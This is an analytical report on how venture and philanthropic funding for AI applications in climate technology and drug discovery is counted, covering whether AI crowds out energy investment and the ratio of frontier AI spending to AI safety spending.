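PitchBook's figure for "AI-linked" climate companies is the best available count of AI applied to climate, but it isn't very good. According to MacDonagh, these companies raised $6.6 billion in 304 deals in 2025, compared with $4.1 billion in 377 deals in 2024. The 2025 amount is about 16% of PitchBook's climate total. Typical uses of AI include monitoring energy production and large areas of farmland or forest.

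The main weakness is that the count includes all of a company's funding, even if AI is only part of its work. If PitchBook classes KoBold as AI-linked, its whole $535 million round counts, although finding minerals also requires geologists and drilling. That one deal would be 8% of the year's total. A heat pump maker that adds a machine-learning controller might also count in full.

The "AI-linked" label is also becoming less informative. MacDonagh and Allaway describe AI as becoming a tool used across climate technology more than a separate category. If most climate companies use AI within a few years, the number of AI-linked companies will approach the total number of climate companies, even if nobody spends more on developing AI for climate problems.

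In other ways the count is too low, because it leaves out internal spending by utilities, weather services and large technology companies, as well as research grants from governments and foundations. For example, the Bezos Earth Fund has promised up to $100 million for a challenge on AI for climate and nature, launched in 2024. If the fund paid out the full amount in a single year, it would add only 1.5% to PitchBook's figure, and some of the money is for biodiversity and food. But foundation money may matter more than the amount suggests, because it can pay for work that investors won't fund, such as open data on forests.

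The $6.6 billion is therefore probably too high an estimate of venture money spent on AI for climate, and we can infer little from it about the total from all sources. For a better estimate, researchers could ask a sample of recipients of the 304 deals what share of their budgets they spend on developing AI. Even a rough answer, such as 20% to 60% (invented figures), would give a range of $1.3–4.0 billion.

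### The evidence that AI draws money away

The IEA says that energy start-ups "faced stiff competition for capital from AI firms" in 2025. It also discusses several other causes of the decline. Its evidence for the competition from AI is a change in shares and a study of large funds.

Energy's share of all venture capital fell to almost 7% in 2025, from an average of 10% over the previous three years, while AI's share rose. This is weak evidence that AI draws money away from energy, because one sector's share falls whenever the rest of the market grows faster, even if no investor moves money out of it. In PitchBook's figures, climate technology's share fell from 10.9% in 2024 to 8.3% in 2025, but its funding barely changed while total venture capital grew from roughly $393 billion to $508 billion. If the total had stayed at $393 billion, climate technology's 2025 share would have been 10.7%,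 so nearly all of the fall came from growth elsewhere.

The first quarter of 2026 is an even clearer case. Climate technology's share fell to 4.3% from 10.6% a year earlier, but its funding rose by 46% to $14.3 billion. Anyone looking only at the share would have concluded that climate start-ups were raising much less money.

The IEA's study of funds is more informative. It covers 50 large funds that had invested over $1 billion in total, and over $100 million in energy, since 2020. Their specialisation in energy has slowed since 2022, as their AI investments have grown. 90% have backed at least one AI company, and they invested an average of $400 million each in AI in 2025. Smaller funds were less likely to have moved towards AI, or did so only in 2025, perhaps because many have a mandate to invest in a particular sector.

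These 50 funds supplied 20–30% of energy venture capital between 2020 and 2025, which in 2024 would have been about $6–9 billion. If they had cut their energy investments by a third to a half, that would account for the $3 billion fall in 2025. But they can't explain the whole decline since 2022. Energy venture capital fell by more than $15 billion in that time, and 30% of the 2022 total is under $13 billion, so even a complete withdrawal by these funds wouldn't account for all of it.

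The study has some problems. A fund's energy share can fall because the fund has grown, just as energy's share of the whole market can fall when the market grows. The IEA's choice of funds also makes a rise in AI investment more likely, because a fund could pass the $1 billion threshold by making several huge AI investments in 2024 and 2025. When several investors share a deal, the IEA assumes that each paid an equal part, so the sums for individual funds are estimates. Axios' *With investing, AI's gain may be energy's loss* (2026) makes the more basic point that the link across the whole market is only a correlation.

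### What each explanation predicts

A better approach is to work out where funding would have fallen if a given cause were the main one, because the commonly suggested causes would have reduced it in different places.

| Suspected cause | What we should see if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Competition from AI | The largest falls in the United States, where AI deals are concentrated, and among general investors who are free to switch sectors |
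| Higher interest rates | Falls in every sector from about 2022, especially in late-stage deals, easing as markets recover |
| Changes in US policy | Falls in the United States in early 2025, mostly in technologies that need subsidies |
| Falling grants | A large fall in counts that include grants and a small one in counts that don't |
| The end of the electric-vehicle boom | Falls in vehicles and batteries, and in countries where those dominate, with other technologies steady |

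The IEA's data by country allow a simple test. Its annex lists how much energy start-ups raised in countries that make up more than 95% of the world total.

| Energy venture capital, billions of 2024 dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.0 | 10.4 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| China | 8.2 | 9.2 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Other listed countries | 14.0 | 13.8 | 11.4 | 9.8 |
| Total | 42.3 | 33.4 | 30.1 | 25.6 |

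American start-ups raised 9% more in 2025 than in 2024, and 34% more than in 2023. Chinese start-ups raised 68% less in 2025 than in 2024. That fall of about $4 billion was nearly 90% of the decline among the listed countries, and outside China the total fell by only 2%. This makes it unlikely that AI was the main cause. Chinese energy start-ups get nearly all their money from Chinese funds, so they weren't competing directly with OpenAI or Anthropic for American investors. They may have lost money to Chinese AI companies, but it would be odd if AI drew away so much more money there than in the United States. China's figures also depend on a handful of very large deals, so a single year is weak evidence of a trend.

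The end of the electric-vehicle boom fits the fall in energy venture capital much better. Venture capital for electric vehicles and their batteries fell from $22 billion to $5 billion between 2021 and 2025, while funding for other energy start-ups was roughly level. In China and India, where vehicles still dominate energy venture capital, total energy venture capital fell sharply in 2025. Investors also had reasons unrelated to AI for leaving, because the industry had matured and five new car makers had gone out of business after raising over $6.5 billion between them.

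AI could have prevented a recovery in energy investment without causing the fall. Without AI, investors who left electric vehicles might have put their money into other energy companies. This is a weaker claim than saying AI caused the fall, and national totals can't test it.

Interest rates explain much of the earlier decline. Total venture capital peaked in 2021 and fell by more than half over the next two years. Funding for American energy start-ups roughly halved in 2023. Late-stage energy funding fell by 40% after 2022 and early-stage funding by only 20%, which is consistent with investors avoiding large, risky commitments. But AI companies also compete for large investments, so the difference between stages doesn't rule out competition from AI. Interest rates are a less convincing explanation for 2025, when other venture capital was recovering and growth-stage climate funding rose by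 78% in Sightline's count.

Public grants to energy start-ups fell from $5.54 billion in 2024 to $1.83 billion in 2025, according to Fritz and Mitterrutzner. Excluding grants shrinks the fall in Oliver Wyman's count from 16% to 4%. The IEA's count already excludes them, so the cuts can't explain its figures directly, but they could with a delay, because a grant often pays for the prototype that persuades a private investor.

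Policy seems to have changed which American companies got money more than how much they got overall. PitchBook's quarterly global total was lowest at the start of 2025, when investors were unsure about tariffs and subsidies, and rose by 39% by the end of the year. Oliver Wyman's figures fell by 77% for low-carbon fuels and 67% for carbon capture, both of which depend heavily on government support. Currence found further falls in the first half of 2026, of 56% for fuels and 61% for carbon companies, though some carbon companies were getting money from advance purchases instead of share sales.

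Data on investor types give mixed evidence on whether AI draws money away from climate. Among investors with more than five start-ups in their portfolios, the share specialising in energy rose from 35% in 2020–2022 to 50% in 2023–2025, which suggests that generalists were leaving. But CTVC reports that specialists pulled back faster than generalists in 2025, the opposite of what we should see if AI were attracting investors who can invest in anything. Some specialists may also have moved towards AI, since a few climate funds have widened their mandates to include AI and robotics. Corporate and public investors, who often have aims beyond a quick return, supplied about 30% of energy venture capital throughout 2021–2025. That share should have risen if only profit-seeking funds had left for AI.

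PitchBook's total for all venture capital fell by 31.9% between 2021 and 2025, even though AI investment grew. Investment outside AI must therefore have fallen by more than 31.9% on average, while investment in climate technology fell by 28.5%. AI may have taken money from start-ups in general, but climate companies lost a slightly smaller share of their funding than the non-AI market as a whole.

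On balance, electric vehicles and China account for most of the recent fall in the IEA's count, and interest rates probably explain much of the earlier fall. AI may plausibly compete with climate for money from large general funds. The effect could be anywhere from negligible to a few billion dollars a year, and the published data are too coarse to narrow that range.

### Data centres as a source of money

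AI also brings money into energy. Data centres' electricity demand grew by 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026). Data centre owners want power that is available day and night, and many want to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. A start-up that can supply such power has wealthy customers.

The investment figures fit this fairly well. In Oliver Wyman's count, nuclear funding rose by 66% to $5 billion in 2025 and storage funding rose by 10% to $6 billion. Fusion and fission made up 44% of Sightline's energy category, or about $6.3 billion. Funding for makers of power-grid equipment also rose, though only to $800 million. In 2026, the geothermal company Fervo raised $1.9 billion and the nuclear company X-energy raised $1 billion by listing on stock exchanges. Demand from data centres produced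 a record quarter for climate venture capital between July and September, according to headlines on PitchBook's *Climate Tech* page.

Some of this would have happened anyway. The US government favours nuclear and geothermal power, factories and cars are using more electricity, and the war in Iran has made countries keener to reduce their dependence on imported fuel. Policy and data-centre demand would both lead to more money for reactors and less for hydrogen, so the shift between technologies doesn't show which mattered more. Contracts would be better evidence. If start-ups with a data-centre customer raised far more than similar start-ups that had none, demand from AI would be the likely reason.

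Much of the money is outside venture capital. Google agreed to buy Intersect Power, a clean energy developer, for $4.75 billion in late 2025, but an acquisition doesn't count as a funding round. Worldwide investment in energy for data centres exceeded $100 billion in 2025, according to GreenTech Lead's *Global Energy Investment to Reach $3.4 Trillion in 2026* (2026). That is nearly four times the IEA's total for energy start-ups, but it covers generators, power equipment and grid upgrades of every kind.

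A good part of the $100 billion goes to gas. Carbon Brief's *AI boom means US is now ‘investing more’ in fossil-fuel power* (2026) reports that orders for new gas-fired power plants reached 130 gigawatts in 2025, the most in 25 years, and that US demand was a major factor. Many technology companies are building gas plants for their own data centres to avoid the queue for grid connections. The $100 billion therefore shouldn't be included in a climate total without a breakdown by fuel.

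Data-centre money also favours reliable electricity and does little for cement, farming or removing carbon dioxide from the air. Total climate funding could therefore stay level while technologies that data centres don't need receive less. The data-centre money may not last, either. CTVC warns that if demand from AI falters, nothing obvious is ready to replace it.

### A stronger test of crowding out

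National totals show only the net result of these two effects. If AI took $3 billion away from American energy start-ups and brought in $4 billion for reactors and batteries, the total would rise by $1 billion and the loss would not show. Separating the two effects requires data on individual funds.

A standard method is to compare two groups of funds before and after the AI boom began in late 2022. One group would be funds that had mostly backed software before 2022 and could easily move into AI. The other would be funds whose rules or expertise kept them out of AI. Sorting funds by what they did before the boom avoids the problem in the IEA's sample, where a fund could qualify because of its AI deals. All the numbers below are invented.

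| Average energy investment per fund ($ million a year) | 2019–2022 | 2023–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds that could easily move into AI | 40 | 25 | −15 |
| Funds that could not | 30 | 24 | −6 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −9 |

Interest rates and policy affect both groups, so the second group's fall of $6 million is an estimate of how much the first group would have fallen without AI. The first group's additional fall of $9 million is the estimated effect of AI. If the first group had 100 funds, the total would be $900 million a year.

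The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. The easiest check is whether they did so before 2022. If software investors had also invested unusually heavily in electric cars, the end of the electric-car boom would look like an effect of AI, so a researcher should repeat the calculation without vehicles and batteries. Running it separately for technologies that data centres buy and those they don't would help distinguish the money AI brings into climate from the money it draws away.

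Following individual start-ups would also be useful. In the IEA's data for 2010–2025, 40% of American energy start-ups that raised a first round raised a second within two years, and 44% never did. If the 40% rate fell more for start-ups whose first backers had moved into AI than for similar ones whose backers hadn't, competition from AI would be affecting which technologies survive. The amount invested can't show this, because a start-up that loses one investor may find another.

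Even a careful study of funds would miss competition for the money that funds raise. Venture funds get their money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families, who may now prefer an AI fund to a climate fund. Both groups in the table would then have less to invest in energy, so comparing them would not show the loss. Climate funds that finished fundraising in 2025 raised $103 billion, 60% of their target. Fundraising was especially hard in the United States, where AI is booming and political support for climate work has weakened, so it is difficult to know whether AI or politics put investors off.

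## Counting money for AI in drug discovery

Isomorphic Labs, a London company that uses AI to design medicines, raised $5 billion in November 2026. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI in drug discovery market?* (2026) puts venture capital for the whole field in 2025 at $2.69 billion across 31 deals, so this round was nearly twice the previous year's total. Funding totals for the field therefore depend heavily on one company, and also on which drug developers a tracker counts as AI companies, because many ordinary developers now use some AI.

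### What makes a drug company an AI company

Published figures for 2025 differ by a factor of 16. Healthcare Innovation's *AI Dominates Healthcare Investment in 2025* (2026) reports Silicon Valley Bank's estimate that AI companies took 46% of the $46.8 billion invested in healthcare. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives $43 billion for AI drug discovery alone.

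| Source | 2025 ($ billion) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| New Market Pitch | 2.7 | Funding rounds for AI drug discovery companies |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 21.5 | Investment in AI healthcare companies of every kind |
| PYMNTS | 43 | Investment and licensing deals in AI drug discovery |

The $43 billion is large because it includes licensing deals, in which a drugmaker buys the rights to a drug or pays another company to find one. The announced value of such a deal includes payments that are due only if the drug succeeds. Across all drug licensing in the first half of 2026, cash at signing was 6% of the announced value, according to J.P. Morgan's *Q2 2026 Biopharma Licensing and Venture Report* (2026). If PYMNTS's $46 billion for those six months were all licensing deals with that same share paid at signing, the cash at signing would be about $2.8 billion. By September 2026, Insilico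 Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed AI drug developer, had signed deals worth up to $7.3 billion that year, but its revenue for the first half was $106.3 million, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026).

The lowest figure, New Market Pitch's estimate of about $308 million for early 2026, has problems too. According to another of its pages, *All the fundraising deals in the AI in drug discovery market*, a $787 million round for Earendil Labs made up 81.5% of first-quarter funding, which implies a total of about $966 million. Both figures can be right only if the lower one predates Earendil's round or leaves it out. Speedinvest (2025), a venture investor, expected European "TechBio" companies alone to raise over $2 billion in 2025. If Speedinvest and New Market Pitch were counting the same kinds of companies, Europe would have raised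 about three-quarters of New Market Pitch's world total for that year. That is hard to believe, since American companies receive about 70% of all biopharma venture capital.

Like the OECD, most trackers classify companies by a database category or by the company's own description, so a drug developer can count as an AI company by mentioning machine learning, even if it spends little of its budget on the technology. BioSpace's *5 biggest venture capital raises of Q3 2026* (2026) cites an investor who sees growing investment in companies "explicitly mentioning the use of AI". Companies have a reason to mention AI in their descriptions when investors are looking for it.

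The "AI drug discovery" label can therefore be applied very broadly. BCC Research's *AI Drug Discovery Investment Surges to $2+ Billion* (2026), a press release for a market report, lists a $600 million round for Kailera Therapeutics among major AI drug discovery deals. Kailera develops obesity drugs related to those already on sale, and its leading candidate is in Phase III trials. Its round could be up to 30% of the $2 billion in the title.

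One test is what a company would have left if it had to buy its AI software from someone else. Kailera would still have its obesity drugs, whereas Chai Discovery, which sells drug-design models to large drugmakers, would have almost nothing. Enveda falls in between because it uses machine learning to find useful molecules in nature, but its $311 million round will also pay for later trials of three drugs. Companies like Enveda belong in a separate category.

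For 2026, the two Isomorphic rounds and those of Earendil, Chai and Enveda already add up to $8.6 billion, more than three times New Market Pitch's total for 2025. Isomorphic raised 83% of the $8.6 billion. Leaving out Enveda would lower the sum by less than 4%, so this year's total depends less on how a tracker defines AI drug discovery than on whether it includes Isomorphic.

### Biotechnology as a whole

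Trackers also disagree on whether biotechnology funding rose or fell in 2025. J.P. Morgan has published two answers from the same database, the first in its *Q4 2025 Biopharma Licensing and Venture Report* (2025). The health data company IQVIA (2026) and S&P Global (2026) cover smaller areas.

| Count | 2025 ($ billion) | Change from 2024 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan, December 2025 | 24.7 | −11% | Worldwide, to 15 December |
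| J.P. Morgan, July 2026 | 29.1 | +10% | Worldwide, full year |
| IQVIA | 24 | −14% | United States and Europe |
| S&P Global | 13.3 | −8% | United States |

J.P. Morgan's second report raised its total for 2025 by $4.4 billion and lowered its total for 2024 by $1.4 billion, which turned a fall between the two years into a rise. A revision to PitchBook's climate total had the same effect. J.P. Morgan's first count missed only the last two weeks of December, so late reporting or reclassification probably explains much of the change. Orrick's *Life Sciences Snapshot* (2026), which uses PitchBook data, also found that American life-sciences funding was higher in 2025 than in either of the previous two years.

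Some trackers exclude many funding rounds by design. J.P. Morgan counted $16.3 billion in 235 rounds for the first half of 2026. *Biotech startup funding gap widens despite rebound in VC investment* (Wu, 2026) reports $9.1 billion, but only for companies backed by 26 particular investors. *Fierce Biotech Fundraising Tracker '26* (Russo, 2026) records only rounds of $50 million or more, which would exclude at least 122 of J.P. Morgan's 235.

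J.P. Morgan's count seems to omit Isomorphic's $2.1 billion round of May 2026. It gives only $1.1 billion for all British companies in that half-year, and its examples of very large rounds start at $435 million. Adding Isomorphic's round would raise the worldwide total for the half-year to $18.4 billion. If an AI total includes large rounds that the biotechnology total omits, AI's calculated share of biotechnology funding will be too high.

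AI drug discovery received about 9% of biopharma venture capital in 2025, based on New Market Pitch's figure and J.P. Morgan's revised one. The share could easily be over 20% in 2026, mostly because of Isomorphic. A rising share doesn't show that other biotechnology companies lost funding to AI. Showing that would take the kind of comparison between funds already described for climate.

### Who pays, and what the money buys

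Isomorphic began in 2021 as a spin-off from Google DeepMind, and Alphabet is its parent company. It has raised money from outsiders three times.

| Date | $ billion | Led by | Other investors include |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 0.6 | Thrive Capital | Alphabet and its venture arm, GV |
| May 2026 | 2.1 | Thrive Capital | Alphabet, GV, CapitalG, MGX, Temasek |
| November 2026 | 5.0 | Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital | Alphabet, Andreessen Horowitz, the UK Sovereign AI Fund |

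The rounds total $7.7 billion. As with Waymo, some of that is Alphabet's own money, and the British fund's share could also appear in a count of public money. The announcements don't list how much each investor contributed.

Isomorphic Labs (2026) plans to spend the latest round on simulation models, drug candidates, computing infrastructure and preparations for clinical trials, but does not say how much will go to each. At the time of the round, it had not disclosed any clinical programme, according to BioSpace's *Isomorphic Labs breaks biotech VC fundraising record with $5B series C*. The company first hoped to start trials by the end of 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion to scale AI-driven drug discovery* (2026). Presumably, almost all its spending so far has gone on work before human trials, but a growing share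 of the new money may go on the trials themselves.

Xaira Therapeutics started in 2024 with more than $1 billion in commitments, led by the American investors ARCH Venture Partners and Foresite Labs. Even Xaira's own accounts might not separate spending on models from spending on laboratory work, because it runs laboratory experiments to produce training data. In 2025, it released one such dataset, which records how about 8 million human cells responded when its scientists turned down individual genes. A separate category for producing training data seems best, because such data can cost far more than the training itself.

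Recursion, a US-listed company, photographs cells in robotic laboratories and trains models on the images. It spent about $314 million on R&D in 2024, including staff, computing, laboratories and trials. That year it also bought Exscientia, another AI drug developer, in a deal worth nearly $700 million, according to PharmaVoice. Recursion paid in its own shares, so the deal transferred ownership of the research but didn't provide $700 million to do more of it. BCC Research's press release still listed Exscientia as a separate market leader in July 2026.

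### From target to approval

Drug development usually starts with a target, such as a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists look for molecules that affect the target, improve the best ones and test them in cells and animals. Phase I trials check safety in a small group of people, Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase III trials test it on a larger scale. Regulators then review the results.

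*How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) estimates the chance of success and the cost of each stage of drug development. The costs include the failed candidates that companies pay for on the way to one approved medicine.

| Stage | Chance of success | Cost per approved medicine ($ million, 2008 prices) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding molecules that affect the target | 80% | 24 |
| Choosing the most promising | 75% | 49 |
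| Improving them | 85% | 146 |
| Tests in cells and animals | 69% | 62 |
| Phase I | 54% | 128 |
| Phase II | 34% | 185 |
| Phase III | 70% | 235 |
| Regulatory review | 91% | 44 |
| Total | | 873 |

Models that design molecules mostly help with the first three stages, which account for $219 million, a quarter of the total. Even if AI made those stages free, each approved medicine would still cost $654 million. Isomorphic's $5 billion would then pay for about seven medicines at 2008 prices, and fewer at today's. An investor who doubled spending on models but left trial budgets unchanged would mostly get more candidates waiting for trials.

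AI could also help by choosing candidates less likely to fail. Raising Phase II success from 34% to 45% would lower the total to about $728 million, because companies would need fewer candidates in Phase II and every earlier stage. PYMNTS reports a 45% Phase II success rate for companies built around AI, compared with 29% for the industry. But a 2024 analysis described by City News Service found no advantage for AI-discovered drugs over ordinary ones. Only ten of its AI-discovered drugs had finished Phase II, and four (40%) had succeeded. With so few drugs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

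Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, accepts that AI-developed drugs haven't yet shown a higher success rate, and says this is mainly because too few have completed late-stage development. Insilico is now testing rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease, in a Phase III trial. The trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each at 47 Chinese sites, and should run until the end of 2029. A better model might have found the drug sooner, but it can't shorten the treatment period.

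Researchers can also use registered trials to estimate roughly how much of a private company's budget goes on patients. If each patient in the rentosertib trial cost $40,000 (an invented figure), the trial would cost about $13 million. A researcher could add up such estimates for all of a company's trials and compare the total with the money it had raised.

### Where AlphaFold belongs

These venture totals exclude Alphabet's spending on AlphaFold, because Google DeepMind built it with money from Alphabet, its parent company. DeepMind has not published the project's cost.

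One full training run of the final AlphaFold 2 model, the version that made accurate predictions routine, took about 11 days on 128 of Google's processor cores, or about $34,000 of computing at an old list price of roughly $1 per core-hour. The staff and failed experiments must have cost far more. The data also cost far more. DeepMind trained the model on about 170,000 protein structures that other scientists had worked out, mostly with public money. At $100,000 each, a commonly quoted average, those structures would have cost $17 billion.

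Counted as a domain application, AlphaFold should go in a column for companies' internal research, with the amount marked as unpublished. It would be wrong to enter zero or to use Isomorphic Labs' funding, which pays for later work at a different company. AlphaFold 3 needs two entries because Isomorphic developed it with DeepMind. Isomorphic's costs belong under spending from its own funds, and DeepMind's under Alphabet's internal research.

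Misclassifying a project like AlphaFold can distort the total for AI drug discovery much more than the total for frontier AI. Suppose AlphaFold cost DeepMind $200 million in one year (an invented figure). Moving that sum from frontier AI to drug discovery would add 7% to New Market Pitch's figure for AI drug discovery, but it would take only about 0.2% off a frontier total the size of Alphabet's 2025 capex of $91.4 billion.

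General AI companies also fund drug discovery by investing in start-ups. OpenAI contributed to Chai's $400 million round in July 2026. If OpenAI used money from its own investors, the same dollars could appear twice as venture capital, first for OpenAI and then for Chai. Those dollars should count as a domain application because they ended up at Chai.

### The diseases investors avoid

More than 40% of the biotechnology start-ups that raised venture capital in early 2026 were working on cancer or immune diseases, and they received a similar share of the money (Wu, 2026, *Cancer, immune drugmakers dominate VC funding so far in 2026*). Isomorphic's internal programmes are mainly in the same two areas. Both groups of diseases affect many patients in rich countries, where insurers and health services can pay high prices.

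Research on diseases of poor countries relies on other sources. G-FINDER, an annual survey by the research group Impact Global Health, counts research spending on diseases that mainly affect developing countries and offer companies little profit. The total was around $4 billion a year in the early 2020s. About 70% went to HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, leaving roughly $1.2 billion for everything else, including sleeping sickness and leishmaniasis. Governments provided most of the money. The United States alone provided nearly half, so a US government decision can change the total more than any AI start-up could.

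G-FINDER sorts spending by disease and type of product, so it doesn't show how much goes to AI. Some of the most useful AI for these diseases may not appear as spending at all. AlphaFold's predictions, for example, are free, and the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a nonprofit developer, has worked with DeepMind on using them against parasitic diseases. But trials still need funding, and DNDi puts the cost of developing an entirely new drug at €60–190 million, including failures. That is much less than Paul and colleagues' estimate, but still a large sum in a field with so little money.

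Rich countries need new antibiotics, but doctors keep them in reserve to limit resistance, so sales are low. The American company Achaogen won approval for an antibiotic in 2018 and went bankrupt within a year. AI can lower the cost of finding an antibiotic, but companies would still have little reason to sell it.

In 2020, MIT researchers used a neural network to identify halicin, a possible antibiotic. Phare Bio, a nonprofit that works with the same group, won up to $27 million in 2024 from ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research. In 2025, Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation put $50 million into a consortium seeking antibiotics against a group of bacteria that is particularly hard to treat, with AI as one of several methods. The two sums total at most $77 million over several years, less than a fifth of Chai's single funding round.

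Large health funders could close some of this gap, but their headline totals cover much more than AI.

| Funder | Amount | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| Chan Zuckerberg Biohub | About $1 billion a year | AI models of cells, computing and laboratory biology |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $125 million in data grants | Public health and biology datasets |
| Wellcome | £16 billion over ten years from 2022 | Health research of all kinds |
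| ARPA-H | $1.5 billion in the 2025 fiscal year | Health research of all kinds |

Adding up the rows would greatly overstate funding for AI in medicine. Individual grants are a better guide. For example, ARPA-H awarded $48.3 million to Every Cure, a nonprofit that uses AI to match existing drugs with other diseases they might treat. Reusing a drug can avoid some early safety work and may suit diseases with few patients, but researchers still have to show that the drug works for the new disease.

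The OpenAI Foundation's data grants are small next to its $25 billion pledge, but public data can help many companies and universities at once. The grants may also benefit frontier AI, because developers could train general-purpose models on the same datasets. Counting the grants under domain applications is still reasonable, since their stated purpose is health.

### Whether companies avoid slow research

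Diseases that are profitable to treat can also receive too little research if results take a long time. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, tested this with cancer trials. Companies usually patent a drug before they test it in people, and a patent lasts 20 years from filing, so a long trial leaves fewer years to sell the drug without competition. Investors may also be impatient and prefer quick results even without a patent deadline.

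Cancer is a good test case because trials that measure survival have to last longer when patients live longer. One trial in advanced prostate cancer took about three years, while another in early prostate cancer took 18. The study combined American survival data for each type and stage of cancer with a register of trials from 1973 to 2011. The register held about 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread, 6,000 for cancers that had not, and only about 500 for prevention. Types and stages of cancer with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 9% fewer trials.

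One objection is that early cancers may need less drug research, since surgeons can often remove them, while patients with advanced cancer have few other options and may be keener to join a trial. Two comparisons count against this. The link between longer survival and fewer trials was weaker in publicly funded research, where patents and investors should matter less. It also disappeared in blood cancers, for which regulators often accept early blood or bone marrow measurements, known as surrogate endpoints, instead of waiting for survival results.

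The comparisons support the patent and impatience explanations but don't prove them. Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways, including how easily doctors can take samples. Public funders may also choose slow projects because companies avoid them. American law can extend a patent to make up for some of the time lost in trials, and it protects new drugs from copies for several years after approval. The paper estimates that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year. That estimate assumes the extra research would have been about as productive as existing research, so it is much less certain than the pattern in the trials.

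One of the paper's remedies is wider use of surrogate endpoints, but a faster measurement helps only if it predicts what patients care about. *The Strength of Association Between Surrogate End Points and Survival in Oncology* (Prasad and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 65 correlations between surrogates and survival and found that just over half were weak. If companies relied on a weak surrogate, they might run more trials and still win approval for drugs that don't help people live longer.

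Funders could address the delay more directly by paying for AI models that predict long-term outcomes from early scans or blood tests. To show that such a model works, researchers would need records that follow patients for many years. A company has little reason to collect those records for its competitors, so public funders may have to pay for them.

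## Turning the counts into a ratio

Funding for frontier AI in 2025 was between 7 and 700 times funding for AI safety, depending on which counts we divide. The low figure compares OpenAI's research spending with a generous estimate of what companies, governments and philanthropists spent on safety. The high figure compares the capital spending of four technology companies with philanthropic grants alone. Both ratios are arithmetically correct, so the choice between them depends on how well the amounts being compared match in year, kind of spending and stage of payment.

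### Venture capital and safety grants

AI firms raised $258.7 billion of venture capital in 2025 by the OECD's count, and the funders in Manifund's table committed about $566 million to AI safety. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a ratio of about 460 to 1.

| Inputs for 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|
| All AI venture capital and Manifund's sum | 457 |
| The same, with the high and low estimates of grants ($603 million and $506 million) | 429–511 |
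| Without venture deals above $1 billion, which were roughly half the total | about 230 |
| Only AI models and infrastructure ($109–145 billion) | 193–255 |
| Only firms with the OECD's "generative AI" label ($35.3 billion) | 62 |

Uncertainty about the grants changes the ratio by little more than a tenth, while the definition of an AI firm can change it sevenfold. Work to improve the ratio should therefore start with the venture capital figures.

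The ratio compares two different kinds of funding. Both sides cover 2025, and both roughly record money when the parties agree a deal or a grant. But investors' money can pay for salespeople, data centres or a driverless-car fleet, and a company may keep it in the bank for years, while most of the grants pay for research, training and policy work.

### Capex and safety grants

The four companies plan $720–740 billion of capex for 2026, by Fitzgerald's tally, and Manifund's funders expect to commit $1.852 billion. The ratio is therefore between 389 to 1 and 400 to 1. With the low estimate of grants, $1.557 billion, it could be as high as 475 to 1.

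Only the year matches here, since the capex buys long-lived equipment and the grants are largely promises. A rough adjustment shows how much the difference in kind matters:

1. The middle of the capex range is $730 billion, or 394 times the grants.
2. If everything lasted six years, as Alphabet's servers do, one year's share would be $122 billion, or 66 times the grants.
3. If 30% of that capacity served research (an invented share), the research part would be $36.5 billion, or 20 times the grants.

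The adjustment leaves out machines from earlier years that are still running, and buildings last longer than six years. Even so, most of the 390 to 1 ratio seems to come from comparing the full price of long-lived equipment with a single year of grants.

### Research spending and all safety spending

A better ratio compares developers' R&D with safety spending from every source. Companies publish no budget for their own safety research, so for the table below I assume it is 1.5% or 10% of R&D, the shares from the earlier example of an invented developer. The low case uses the inputs that make the ratio smallest, and the high case uses those that make it largest.

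| $ million, 2025 | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' R&D | 19,180 | 31,830 |
| Safety research within that R&D | 1,918 | 477 |
| Philanthropic grants | 603 | 506 |
| British and American government institutes | 98 | 98 |
| All safety spending | 2,619 | 1,081 |
| R&D other than safety | 17,262 | 31,353 |
| Ratio of other R&D to all safety spending | 7 to 1 | 29 to 1 |

The low case includes only OpenAI's R&D. The high case adds all of Anthropic's operating expenses, which is certainly too much. The government row combines UK AISI's budget for 2025/26 with the $10 million that Congress gave CAISI for 2026, as a stand-in for 2025.

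The assumed safety share affects the ratio far more than any other input. In the high case, raising that share alone from 1.5% to 10% lowers the ratio from 29 to 8. Switching to the higher grant total instead lowers it only to 27.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are missing from the counts. If including them doubled the R&D in both cases, and they spent the same share of it on safety, the low ratio would rise only from 7 to 8 and the high ratio from 29 to 40, because their safety research would count too. If developers spend a share *s* of their R&D on safety, the ratio cannot exceed (1 − *s*)/*s*, however large their budgets get. That limit is 9 to 1 at 10% and about 66 to 1 at 1.5%. A ratio much higher than 66 to 1 implies either that companies do almost no safety research of their own or that the calculation omits it.

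This is the most closely matched ratio that the safety figures allow. The years are close, and most of the money on both sides pays for research. But the ratio compares R&D expenses with philanthropic commitments. Removing the roughly $36 million that two of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants set aside for later years would raise the high case from 29 to 30, so the mismatch probably isn't serious.

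### AI and energy venture capital

The IEA counted $27.0 billion of venture capital for energy start-ups in 2025. Dividing the OECD's $258.7 billion by that figure gives 9.6, or about 10 to 1. The ratio is matched because both figures cover venture capital from the same year and at the same stage.

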